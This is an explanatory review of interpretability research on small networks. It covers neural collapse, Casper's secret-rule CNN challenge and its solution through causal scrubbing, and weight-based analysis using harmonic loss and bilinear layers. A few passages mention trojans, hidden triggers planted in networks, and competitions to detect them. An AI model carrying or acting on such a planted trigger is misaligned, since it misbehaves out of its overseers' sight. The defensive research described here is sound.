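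*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a measure without this gap. It divides the average squared distance between an image's activations and its class average by the average squared length of the centred class averages. The activations of training images also collapsed by this measure in many settings. The paper names exceptions on CIFAR-10 and two other colour-image datasets, but none on MNIST.

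Papyan and colleagues also report higher test accuracy at the end of training than when training error first reached zero. On MNIST it rose from 99.40% to 99.56% for VGG11, from 99.32% to 99.71% for ResNet18 and from 99.65% to 99.70% for DenseNet40. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because for each network they tried 25 learning rates and kept the one with the best test result at the end, which favours the final score over the earlier one. On ImageNet, test accuracy fell for two of the three networks.

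### How much besides the digit remains

If collapse were complete, every training image of a 7 would produce the same activations in the last hidden layer, so a probe could not recover the slant of the 7 or the thickness of the pen from them. Each neuron would have only ten possible activations on the training set, and the images that activate it most would be an arbitrary selection from a single digit. A researcher looking for stroke detectors would have to examine an earlier layer or a network saved earlier in training.

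Full collapse would also erase information about similarity between digits. The averages for 4 and 9 would be as far apart as those for 0 and 1, and the network would give all nine wrong digits the same probability. Hinton and colleagues' student network could not have learned about 3s from a fully collapsed teacher's outputs on the training images.

Practical networks stop short of this. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) argues that this is partly because the last layers cannot freely rearrange the activations they receive. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) showed in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that even a small amount of remaining variation within a class can hold a lot of information. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its activations collapsed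 into five groups.

Within each group, the two original classes still formed separate clusters. Yang and colleagues used a clustering program that had no access to the original labels to split each group in two, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting clusters. The classifier identified the original ten classes in the test set with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training images. A low value on a collapse measure means that variation within a class is small compared with the distances between classes. A new classifier can amplify small differences, so only a probe can show whether the information is gone.

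### Test images

The main objection to neural collapse as an account of what networks learn is that it occurs on the training images, not on test images. Hui and colleagues measured both in several CNNs on five datasets, including MNIST, and found that within-class variation in the activations never became negligible for test images. They also argue that test images cannot, in general, collapse fully onto the correct class averages, because this would require even a network trained on ten images to classify new images as well as any classifier could.

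To test how useful collapsed activations are, they trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to separate odd from even digits, using 1,000 MNIST images. They saved it at several points in training, then trained each saved version further to recognise all ten digits, using 500 other images. The more collapsed versions ended up less accurate, which fits the idea that the network had discarded differences between, say, 3 and 5. But they measured accuracy on only 100 images, so a gap of a few percentage points could be chance, and the more collapsed versions had also trained for longer.

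The result is compatible with the 93% accuracy on merged CIFAR-10 classes, because collapsed features can preserve differences between the original classes and still be a worse starting point for further training. The tasks also differ, since Hui and colleagues merged five digits into each label and used far fewer images.

Those who think collapse is linked to generalisation reply that training can still improve the network after it classifies every training image correctly. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) notes that the margin between two classes can keep growing, which leaves more room for unfamiliar images. This is a plausible reason for better test accuracy, and it doesn't require test images to collapse. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) cites a theoretical result supporting the link, but concludes that collapse on test images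 depends too much on the data to explain generalisation.

Because of this gap, interpretability results depend on the choice of images. A neuron may look like a pure digit detector on the training set but respond to differences in handwriting on the test set. Researchers should report results for both sets, along with how long they trained the network.

### Earlier layers and silent neurons

Earlier layers collapse less. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) measured every hidden layer of an MLP and the convolutional layers of two CNNs. The variation within classes shrank mainly in the first few layers and then levelled off, while the class averages kept moving apart through the whole network. On MNIST, assigning each image to the class with the nearest average in a fairly early layer already gave the same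 answers as the full network. This comparison used only training images, so the later layers may still help with new ones.

Collapse seems to spread backwards through the network. When Hui and colleagues trained their MLP on 1,000 labelled digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest, and the first hidden layer least, though they describe this as preliminary. It suggests that stroke detectors in the first layer are the most likely to survive long training.

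Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto examined single neurons in the last hidden layer. By the end of training, an average of 26% of these neurons were zero on all of a given digit's training images, up from 14% before the terminal phase. About 60% of the neurons were silent for some digits and active for others. Many neurons therefore became crudely selective late in training. This may be because ReLU activations can't be negative, and equally spaced class averages are easiest to form from neurons that switch off for whole classes.

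They also measured how strongly the neurons' activations correlate across images of one digit. These correlations became less stable as the activations collapsed, though one might expect the opposite. When they split the images of a digit in half and compared the correlations in the two halves, the difference had grown 81-fold from its value before training. Correlations ignore the size of the variation, so after collapse they describe tiny differences between nearly identical activations, which may be largely noise. Silent neurons account for part of the increase, but most of it remained after a correction for them. This instability is worth checking for when grouping neurons by their correlations within a digit.

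### Language models

A language model also ends with a softmax, over the tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next, but it has too many classes to be limited to a few dimensions as a digit classifier is. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained 230 small models on children's stories with 29,233 different tokens, while the last layer had at most 1,024 neurons. The differences between rows of weights can then span the whole layer, which leaves no direction that the softmax must ignore. There are also too many tokens for their averages to all be equally far apart.

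Partial collapse still increased with size and training. The activations before the same next token varied less, their averages spread more evenly, and the nearest-average rule agreed with the model more often. But the final weights did not line up with the averages. In 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, agreement with the nearest-average rule accounted for 49% of the variation in loss on new text.

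Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, argues that language models cannot collapse fully, however long they train. This follows from the formula for pⱼ / pₖ. If "cat" is twice as likely as "dog" in one context and half as likely in another, (vⱼ − vₖ) · h must differ between the contexts, so h must differ too. Abrahao proves for a simple case with two options that the variation in h must be at least proportional to the information the context gives about the choice. MNIST doesn't require this variation, because nearly every image has one clearly correct answer.

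In 13 of 14 language models, 79% to 91% of the variance was among contexts followed by the same token. The share was 69% in the other model, GPT-2 XL. The share showed no consistent trend with model size, although the largest model had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. This supports the view that the variation stores context and is not a sign of unfinished training.

Abrahao also rejects some earlier evidence for equally spaced averages, including his own. If K centred averages have equal lengths, their average cosine is always −1/(K − 1), however training has arranged them. For example, if four classes have averages of 1, 1, −1 and −1 along a single direction, two pairs of classes coincide, but the average cosine is still −1/3, the same as for four equally spaced averages. This objection doesn't apply to the MNIST evidence, because Papyan and colleagues measured how far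 each pair's cosine was from the ideal and how much the cosines varied across pairs.

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) applies the same argument to language models answering multiple-choice questions with four options. At most four of the 2,047 to 4,095 dimensions in the models it covers affect the logits of the four answers. Adding a sensor reading to the prompt can therefore change the activations a great deal but hardly affect the choice. To find out whether the model used the reading, a researcher should measure the change inside those few dimensions.

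## A hidden labelling rule recovered from a trained CNN

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers knew what their networks had learned to do because they had chosen the labels. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published a small CNN that sorts MNIST images into two classes by a rule he had made up and kept secret. He challenged others to recover the rule and explain how the network applies it.

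The challenge was a criticism of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computation inside a network. As Casper wrote in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), much of the field's progress came from "streetlight" projects, in which researchers picked models and tasks that suited their methods. Researchers who look at many parts of a network and publish the one with the tidiest explanation learn little about how well their method works on the rest.

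Casper also objected to the tasks. If a person could write a short program for a task, the researcher can guess the mechanism in advance and look for it. But nobody needs a neural network for such a task, and he doubted that dangerous faults in large models would have such simple mechanisms. The analyses also took a lot of expert labour, even though the networks were very small.

When the labelling rule is secret, researchers can't choose their own task, and they can check their answer against the actual rule. The task can still be unrealistic, and Casper called his own puzzles "completely toy".

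### The puzzle

The secret rule puts about half of all MNIST images in class 1 and the rest in class 0. Casper trained the CNN on 50,000 labelled images, and it classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. He deliberately left the remaining errors in, because networks used in practice seldom learn an exact solution.

Solvers received the network and the images but not the labels. They also got hints that the rule fits in one sentence and that a certain picture of a handwritten 1 "may be helpful". They could find the rule by any means, but to win they had to explain the network's mechanism and give evidence for it.

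Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle at a hackathon, along with a second one about a small transformer. Each puzzle took the two about 24 working hours, according to their *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), and the final tests and write-up took a few more days. Several other people who tried one or both puzzles told Casper they were stuck.

### A V in the last hidden layer

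The CNN's last hidden layer has 200 neurons, which feed two logits. The network answers "class 1" when the logit for class 1 exceeds the logit for class 0. With only two classes, a single direction in the layer affects the answer. This is the logit-difference direction, v₁ − v₀, where v₁ and v₀ are the weights into the logits for class 1 and class 0.

To find out what the neurons respond to, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also applied PCA to the layer. The first two PCA directions account for about 90% of the variance, and all the images plotted along them form a V. Images that the network puts in class 0 lie near the corner, and class 1 images lie along both arms.

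The most useful clue in the network itself was that class 1 contains two different kinds of image. The logit difference alone would have hidden this, because it rises for both kinds. Every neuron with a noticeable effect pushes the answer towards class 1, so class 0 seems to be the default when no neuron detects anything.

To find out what the arms represent, they made images by gradient ascent. Images optimised for the logit-difference direction, the PCA directions and the arms were hard to interpret. They then made one for each of the 200 neurons, and two kinds stood out: a 1 with stripes, and a 1 with the bright and dark areas swapped. The neurons that produced the striped images contributed most to one arm, and those that produced the swapped images contributed most to the other.

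The picture from the hint supported this reading, since it lies further out along the first arm than any other image. The image furthest out along the second arm is a 0, which didn't help them. But when they ran the negative of the hint picture through the network, it landed exactly in line with the second arm. Here the top image was less informative than the optimised ones, because few people would look at a 0 and think of an inverted 1.

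### The rule

By trial and error, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then found a score that separates the two classes. For an image x and the clue picture c, it is

s(x) = Σ xᵢ (cᵢ − ½)

summed over the pixels, with xᵢ from 0 to 255 and cᵢ from 0 to 1. Their rule puts an image in class 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and in class 1 otherwise. About 17,000 of the 60,000 training images lie above this band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it. The rule gives the same answer as the network for 96.2% of images.

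If we treat every pixel of the clue as either blank or full ink, the score is half the image's ink on the clue's stroke minus half its ink elsewhere. An image is in class 0 if its ink elsewhere exceeds its ink on the stroke by the equivalent of about 61 to 136 full pixels. If the excess is smaller, the image counts as similar to the clue, and if it is larger, the image counts as similar to the negative.

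Heimersheim and Hobbhahn call the two kinds "1" and "anti-1", which is a little misleading. The training set has fewer than 7,000 images of a 1, so at least 10,000 of the images that count as similar to the clue must show other digits, probably digits written small or with a thin pen. The "anti-1" images are mostly digits with a lot of ink away from the middle, such as a bold 0.

Casper confirmed the solution. His rule uses the L1 distance between an image and the clue, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. Images at a small or large distance belong to class 1, and those at a medium distance to class 0. The two rules look different but are nearly the same. With both pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel adds xᵢ to the distance where the clue is blank and 1 − xᵢ where the clue has full ink. The total is therefore

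L1 distance = N − 2s(x)

where N is the number of inked pixels in the clue. A small distance corresponds to a high score and a large distance to a low one. The match is not perfect, because the real clue has some grey pixels at the edges of its stroke.

The rule also explains the shape of the plot. A network could apply it with just two ReLU neurons:

a = max(0, s + 7,762) and b = max(0, −17,305 − s)

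The image is in class 1 if either a or b is positive. They are never both positive, so a plot of a against b is two lines that meet at a corner, where both are zero. This idealised network has the same V shape, the same two kinds of neuron and the same lack of neurons for class 0 as Casper's CNN, but Casper's CNN spreads the two detectors over many neurons.

### Setting neurons to their minimum

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had done the first two by sorting the layer into 48 "1" detectors, 31 "anti-1" detectors and 121 neurons that seemed to do nothing. They then tested these descriptions by ablation.

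Their first attempt, fixing the detectors at zero, gave confusing results. Removing the "anti-1" detectors moved nearly all images into class 1, although these neurons are supposed to be evidence for class 1. This happened because the neurons' activations are below zero when they detect nothing, so fixing them at zero increases the activations.

A made-up example with one detector of each kind shows the effect. Suppose the "anti-1" detector normally outputs −2, and the logit difference is the sum of both activations plus 1. A positive difference means class 1.

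| Image | "1" detector | "Anti-1" detector | Logit difference | "Anti-1" set to 0 | "Anti-1" set to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the clue | 4 | −2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Similar to the negative | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

When the detector is set to zero, the network still correctly classifies the image it should now misclassify, and it misclassifies the ordinary image. Setting the detector to −2 instead changes the class of only the image similar to the negative, as it should.

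Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore removed neurons by setting each one to its minimum over the dataset. They split the images into two groups by score and counted how often the network's answer stayed the same. For images on the "anti-1" side, removing the 31 "anti-1" detectors left only about half of the answers unchanged, while removing the 48 "1" detectors changed hardly any. The pattern was reversed for images on the other side.

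The damaged network is probably not guessing, although they describe its 50% accuracy as chance. About half of the images on each side belong to class 0. If the network puts every image in class 0 once its detectors are removed, it gets those images right and the rest wrong.

This result is much cleaner than those from single-neuron ablations on ordinary digit classifiers. Each group of neurons also serves as a control for the other, since removing 48 neurons of the wrong kind did almost nothing. But the right replacement value depends on the network. Setting neurons to their minimum works here because every detector is off at its lowest activation. If a neuron carried information by going down as well as up, its minimum would be a strong signal.

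### Causal scrubbing

The final test avoids choosing a constant at all. In a resampling ablation, the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with the one it has on another, randomly chosen input. The neuron still outputs typical values, but they no longer have anything to do with the current input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this into a test of a whole explanation. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, argues that if an explanation is correct, it tells us which activations we can swap without changing the network's behaviour. The test then makes all of those swaps at once:

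1. Write the explanation as a diagram of simple computations, and match each one to a part of the network.
2. For a given input, go through the matched parts. For each, pick a random other input on which the diagram computes the same value there, and use the part's activation on that input.
3. For the parts that the explanation calls unimportant, use activations from any random input.
4. Work backwards from the output in this way, so that different parts of the network end up running on different inputs.
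5. Repeat this for many inputs, and compare the network's performance with that of the intact network.

Suppose that a network receives three numbers and answers "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. A proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C doesn't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. We can replace C's activation with its activation on any input. If these replacements change the network's answer, something in the explanation is wrong.

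Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied this to the 200-neuron layer. For each image, they used the score to decide which other images could supply activations:

| Neurons | Image similar to the clue | Image similar to the negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 "1" detectors | An image with nearly the same score | Any image not similar to the clue | Any image not similar to the clue |
| 31 "anti-1" detectors | Any image not similar to the negative | An image with nearly the same score | Any image not similar to the negative |
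| 121 unused neurons | Any image | Any image | Any image |

With all these swaps in place, the network gave its original answer for 93–94% of images. Agreement stayed in that range when "nearly the same score" meant a difference of up to 1%, and fell below 93% when larger differences were allowed.

Strictly speaking, causal scrubbing only allows swaps between inputs with exactly the same value in the diagram. Redwood acknowledges that this is awkward for explanations that involve a continuous quantity, like the score here. Allowing small differences is a sensible change, and the results hardly depended on exactly how small they were.

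### What the other 6% consists of

At least part of the shortfall comes from the network's mistakes, the 3.8% of images on which it disagrees with the rule. When one of these images goes through the test, its detector activations are replaced with activations from images that the rule treats the same way, so the scrubbed network will usually give the rule's answer instead of the original one. This caps the agreement at roughly 96%. The remaining two or three percentage points may come from images close to the edge of the band, or from "unused" neurons that have a small effect.

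The 3.8% is also close to the network's error rate of 4.4%. If both figures held for the same set of images, the guessed rule and the secret one could disagree on as few as 0.6% of them or as many as 8.2%, depending on how many of the network's errors are also images where the guessed rule and the network disagree. Now that we know the secret rule, the low end is far more likely. When the guessed rule disagrees with the network, it is probably because the network has misclassified the image in most cases. The explanation therefore covers the rule the network approximates but not why the network sometimes fails to follow it.

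The failures matter to Casper because he wants interpretability to find faults such as trojans, which are hidden triggers planted to make a network misbehave. A trigger present in one image out of a thousand would lower the agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points, so 94% agreement can't rule it out.

It's also hard to say how good 94% is. With two classes of about equal size, a scrambled network would match the original's output about half the time. On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, the result is about 88%. Redwood uses a similar scale for the loss, where 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. On that scale, an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced scored between 72% and 88%, depending on how much detail Redwood tested. For a language model that continues repeated text, a first explanation scored 35% and a revised one 86%.

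One of the method's developers commented under Redwood's post that they no longer knew what such numbers mean, although they would lean towards calling an explanation basically correct if it scored something like 95%. Another developer, Buck Shlegeris, wrote that the low scores led Redwood to give up interpretability research, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Someone pointed out in reply that the method has been reasonably successful on tiny models, including both of Casper's.

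Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could have run the same test with the 200 neurons assigned to the three groups at random, as a baseline. If the random groups also preserved, say, 85% of the answers, 94% would be much less impressive.

### False explanations that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests causal scrubbing on small computations whose workings are known. In one experiment, a program adds four digits in a fixed order, and the method is applied to 24 explanations, each with a different order. The correct explanation had no error, and explanations that got more of the steps wrong generally had larger errors.

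But it also accepted some false explanations. This can happen, for example, when the swaps correct some of the network's mistakes and cause an equal number of new ones, which leaves average performance unchanged. This is mainly a risk when the network already makes errors, as Casper's CNN does. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn avoided it by comparing answers image by image, so that ten corrected mistakes and ten new ones count as twenty disagreements.

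The other problem, which does apply to them, is that causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same thing inside a single part of the diagram. The paper's example is a program that checks whether 1/x₀ is smaller than 1/x₁. For positive numbers, this is the same as checking whether x₀ is larger than x₁, so the explanation "the program checks whether x₀ is larger than x₁" gets a perfect score, even though the program never compares x₀ and x₁ directly.

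The diagram of the CNN shows the score s as a single box containing everything between the pixels and the 200 neurons. The test shows that the detectors behave as if the network had computed s. It is still unknown how the convolutional filters produce this behaviour, and whether the network computes something closer to Casper's distance, which is almost the same function.

Redwood gives a related warning that causal scrubbing will hardly detect when someone confuses two properties of the images that usually go together. Total ink is an obvious property to confuse with s, since a bold digit tends to have more ink away from the clue's stroke. One could run the same test with total ink in place of s and check how far the agreement drops.

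All the swapped activations also come from real MNIST images, so the test provides little evidence about unusual inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows that this can matter in language models. It studies them through networks trained to stand in for parts of them, in which only a few labelled features are active at a time. For one such network attached to GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym could reduce the average overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after to 37%. GPT-2 itself also changed its predicted next word for 21% of these small edits, so the explanation is not always the source of the instability. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn report trying only one unusual input on the CNN, the negative of the clue, and the result matched their explanation's prediction.

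### How much the clue helped

Casper regrets including the picture of the 1. One person used it to find the rule by trying things out on the network, without looking inside. Finding the correct rule is therefore no evidence that an interpretability method works. In Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's case, the evidence is the mechanism, which nobody could have guessed from the picture.

They did rely on the clue for the exact rule, which has the clue's pixels in its formula. Casper is confident that they would have managed without it, which seems plausible. The optimised images already showed a 1 and its negative before they used the clue, and the V showed that class 1 has two parts. They would still have needed the exact shape of the 1. They could have estimated it by fitting a weighted sum of the pixels to each image's position along the V, which closely tracks the score. The fitted weights should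 look like the clue with ½ subtracted from each pixel.

### A rule that the network had not learned

The second puzzle had a different outcome. Casper trained a one-layer transformer to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes by another secret rule, and it classified 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network computes two values, each the sum of one stored number for the first input and one for the second, and outputs "class 1" if both values are above their thresholds. This explanation preserved 94% of the network's performance under causal scrubbing, about the same as for the CNN.

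But they didn't find the rule, and argued that nobody could recover it from the network, because the network had never learned it and had mostly memorised the training pairs in compressed form, filling in the gaps from nearby ones. Casper's rule combined a remainder after division by 8 with several inequalities, some involving square roots. He accepted the solution "with an asterisk".

A high causal scrubbing score supports an explanation of the network, but the network may not have learned the rule behind the labels. This makes secret rules harder to use as tests. If a solver fails to recover the rule, the method may have failed, or the network may have learned something else that gives mostly the same answers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn don't consider the second outcome a loss, since they wanted to understand the network.

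Casper was more pessimistic. He thinks tidy results on hand-picked tasks have encouraged the idea that networks contain neat programs. If networks often interpolate between examples instead, understanding one won't necessarily teach us anything about the subject it was trained on. He also noted that the solution doesn't explain why the transformer's errors all lie near curved boundaries between the classes. The solvers checked a simplified version of the transformer and found that its errors occur where one of the two values is close to its threshold. The same check on the CNN would show whether its errors lie near the edges of the band.

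### Secret rules and ordinary digits

Casper called the CNN solution "a clear win" for mechanistic interpretability. The win is real, but the rule suited the method unusually well. The network only needs to compute a weighted sum of each image's pixels and compare it with two thresholds, which is why two PCA directions captured nearly everything and 79 neurons fell into two groups. Casper didn't choose the rule to be easy to interpret, but a rule this simple has a good chance of producing a network that is easy to describe.

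Networks trained on ordinary digit labels are much harder to reverse engineer. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team describes trying to do this for MNIST networks with a single hidden layer. Networks without a hidden layer were fairly easy to analyse, because one can see which pixels support each digit. With the hidden layer, the neurons seemed inscrutable. The team found the problem harder than expected and eventually moved on to language models. Casper's puzzle used the same images, and the team's networks were simple, so the labels probably explain much of the difference in difficulty. A ten-digit classifier has to make up to nine independent comparisons, and no short rule defines what a digit such as 4 looks like.

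Puzzles with known answers can still be useful. In a discussion under Casper's article, one reader argued that toy problems need few resources, are accessible to more people, and help isolate one difficulty at a time. Researchers can try immature ideas on them and drop the ones that don't scale. Casper replied that the field's reliance on toy problems has helped make it unproductive. Both can be right, because the reader is defending toy problems as a first test and Casper is objecting to work that never moves beyond them.

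Recent writers mostly favour a mix of toy examples and more important problems. Barez and colleagues note a growing demand for reproducible, falsifiable claims. A hidden labelling rule suits this because a wrong guess is easy to expose. *Unboxing the Black Box* points out that applying results from toy models to large ones may depend on the universality hypothesis, the unproven idea that different networks learn similar features and mechanisms. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field, urges researchers to work on problems that matter instead of only on toy examples.

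Bau Lab is continuing the puzzle format in 2026 with *Mech Interp Puzzles*, publishing small trained networks and asking people to work out their algorithms. In one puzzle, the network counts how many different symbols appear in a list of ten. The task is public and only the mechanism is unknown, so solvers can guess likely algorithms in advance, which Casper wanted to prevent.

The other form uses larger networks. Casper's group hid trojans in a CNN for photographs and asked for pictures that would help people to recognise the triggers. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, 100 people answered multiple-choice questions with eight options each, and with the best existing method they chose the right trigger 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The competition ended in March 2024 with four successful entries, one of which set a new record. Trojans are closer to the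 faults that Casper worries about, and because the triggers are known, researchers can compare methods directly. But finding a trigger requires much less understanding than explaining how the network detects it.

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a stricter standard for explaining small models. It offers a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has fully explained. It treats an explanation as a way to estimate a network's loss from its mechanism, and judges the estimate by its accuracy for a given amount of computation. The CNN puzzle is still partly open by that standard, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule predicts almost no errors, while the network gets 4.4% of the test images wrong. A full explanation would also have to predict that error rate.

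## Reading a network's computation from its weights alone

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out what the neurons in Casper's CNN detect by running tens of thousands of images through it. A network's weights determine its answer to every possible image, so they must encode even a hidden trigger that appears in no test image. Reading the weights directly could therefore reveal behavior that testing misses, but it is difficult even for a network with one hidden layer.

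### First-layer weights as pictures

A researcher can draw the 784 weights of a first-layer neuron as a 28-by-28 picture, with positive weights light and negative weights dark. scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example in a Python library's documentation, does this for 16 of the 40 hidden neurons in an MLP with 95.3% test accuracy. It suggests using the pictures to check the training. Weights without visible structure may belong to neurons that the network doesn't use, and very large weights may mean that the learning rate was too high or the penalty on large weights too low.

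Such pictures often look like noise even when the network is accurate, partly because of how training changes the weights. Each training image changes a neuron's incoming weights by a multiple of the image. If a pixel near the corner is blank in every training image, its weight therefore keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. Noise can also remain in the weights of neighbouring pixels, which usually have almost the same brightness. If both are 0.8, weights of 3 and −2 add 0.8 to the neuron's total, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Both pairs fit the data about equally well, so much of the random difference between neighbouring weights can survive training. Longer training gives much smoother pictures, according to scikit-learn's documentation, probably because the accumulated changes outweigh the initial noise.

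Even a clear picture of a neuron's incoming weights may not show a recognisable stroke. A 7 has much of its ink near the top, so the way MNIST centres digits puts its lower end closer to the bottom edge than a 1's. A neuron can help separate the two by responding to ink near that edge, whatever the shape above it. The picture also omits the neuron's outgoing weights, which determine whether that ink counts for or against each digit.

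### Weights that look like digits

A linear classifier has no hidden layer, so each digit has a single picture. With ordinary training, these pictures are noisy too. Baek and colleagues point out that the standard loss gives a network no incentive to bring the weights of irrelevant background pixels to zero. Their alternative, harmonic loss, replaces the logits with distances. If wₖ is the list of weights for digit k and x is the image, then

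dₖ = ‖wₖ − x‖

pₖ = dₖ⁻ⁿ / (d₀⁻ⁿ + d₁⁻ⁿ + … + d₉⁻ⁿ)

The loss is still −log pₖ for the correct digit. A larger exponent n gives the nearest digit more of the probability. If an image is at distance 1 from the weights for 7 and distance 2 from the weights for every other digit, the probability of a 7 is 31% for n = 2 and 99% for n = 10. The loss for an image reaches its minimum when wₖ equals the image, whereas standard training can always lower the loss by making the logits larger.

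Baek and colleagues compared two linear classifiers, one trained with harmonic loss and one standard, which reached 92.49% and 92.50% accuracy. The harmonic classifier's weights look like the ten digits, and most of its weights at the edge of the image are almost exactly zero.

The formula explains why. Once training has converged, the gradient with respect to wₖ is zero, which gives

wₖ = (Σ aₓ x) / (Σ aₓ), where aₓ = (yₓ − pₖ(x)) / dₖ(x)²

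Both sums run over the training images, and yₓ is 1 if image x shows digit k and 0 otherwise. So wₖ is a weighted average of the images, with positive coefficients for images of k and negative coefficients for all others. A pixel that is blank in every image therefore has a weight of zero.

The near-identical accuracy is no coincidence either. Expanding the square gives

‖wₖ − x‖² = ‖x‖² − 2wₖ · x + ‖wₖ‖²

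In the squared distance ‖x − wₖ‖², the term ‖x‖² is the same for every digit, so the nearest digit is the one with the largest 2wₖ · x − ‖wₖ‖². This is a linear classifier with a constant for each digit. To see why it classifies an image as a 4 rather than a 9, we still have to look at the difference w₄ − w₉, which need not resemble either digit. Harmonic loss removes noise from the pictures of the weights, but it was applied here to a network that was already fairly easy to analyse.

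Baek and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small with harmonic loss. The model's loss on new text was 3.146, compared with 3.159 for the standard version. In twelve sets of related words, quadruples such as "jump", "jumped", "fasten" and "fastened" came closer to forming parallelograms than in the standard version when plotted along two PCA directions. But the harmonic model was trained with a learning rate ten times as high, so the loss function may not account for the whole difference.

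In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) tried other distances in image classifiers and language models. Euclidean distance was rarely the best, and a distance based on the angle between wₖ and the activations was the most reliable. They measured interpretability by how few PCA directions capture most of the variance in the last layer. This is a weak measure because neural collapse also confines a digit classifier's activations to about nine dimensions, whether or not its weights are interpretable.

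### Bilinear layers

The main obstacle in a network with a hidden layer is ReLU, because it makes the weights that matter depend on the image. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this by changing the network. Each hidden neuron in a bilinear layer has two lists of incoming weights, l and r, and outputs the product of two weighted sums:

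hᵢ = (lᵢ · x)(rᵢ · x)

The logits are weighted sums of these products. With vₖᵢ as the weight from neuron i to digit k,

zₖ = Σᵢ vₖᵢ (lᵢ · x)(rᵢ · x) = xᵀBₖx, where Bₖ = Σᵢ vₖᵢ lᵢrᵢᵀ

Bₖ is the interaction matrix of digit k. Its entry in row a, column b is the weight on the product of inputs a and b in that digit's logit. The same matrix applies to every image, so studying it instead of the neurons loses no information.

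The table contains some redundancy. Since xₐx_b is the same as x_bxₐ, only the sum of the two matching entries affects the logit. We can replace both with their average:

Qₖ = ½ (Bₖ + Bₖᵀ)

This symmetric table gives exactly the same logits. A theorem of linear algebra guarantees that any such table splits into eigenvectors uⱼ, which are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, each with a number λⱼ called its eigenvalue:

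zₖ = λ₁(u₁ · x)² + λ₂(u₂ · x)² + …

A network that simply multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂, makes a good example. B has a 1 in row 1, column 2 and zeros elsewhere, so Q has ½ in both off-diagonal places. Its eigenvalues are ½, along (1, 1), and −½, along (1, −1). After scaling the directions to length 1, this gives

x₁x₂ = ¼ (x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ − x₂)²

For the inputs 3 and 2, the right side is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6, which is 3 × 2. If only one input is on, the two terms cancel, so the product is nonzero only when both are on.

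An image's overlap with an eigenvector is squared, so the eigenvector's sign doesn't matter. An image that overlaps strongly with the positive regions has the same effect as one that overlaps equally strongly with the negative regions, and an image that overlaps both about equally has little effect. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the effect raises or lowers the logit.

### Eigenvectors on MNIST

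Pearce and colleagues trained networks with a linear layer, a bilinear layer and ten logits, and plotted each digit's eigenvectors as images. The eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue usually shows a characteristic stroke or a typical example of the digit. For 5, the top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. Those with negative eigenvalues respond to ink that a 5 shouldn't have, such as a curve at the upper right. The strongest negative eigenvector for 4 covers an area where ink would probably turn the digit into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors mostly detect edges, such as the edges of the gap between trouser legs.

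Most of the 512 eigenvalues are close to zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by just 0.01%, or about one test image. Individual decisions are also fairly easy to follow. For one badly written 5, the positive eigenvectors raised the logits for 5, 6 and 8 by about the same amount, but the negative eigenvectors lowered the logit for 5 the least, so the network classified it correctly. A 2 with a flat top and a steep diagonal activated the top eigenvector of 7, and the network misread it as a 7.

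Networks trained from different random starts had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. This consistency is a practical advantage over single neurons, which differ from run to run. Part of the similarity must come from the digits, because any two images of a 3 overlap. Comparing each eigenvector with the average image of its digit would show how much of the similarity remains unexplained by the digits' shared shape.

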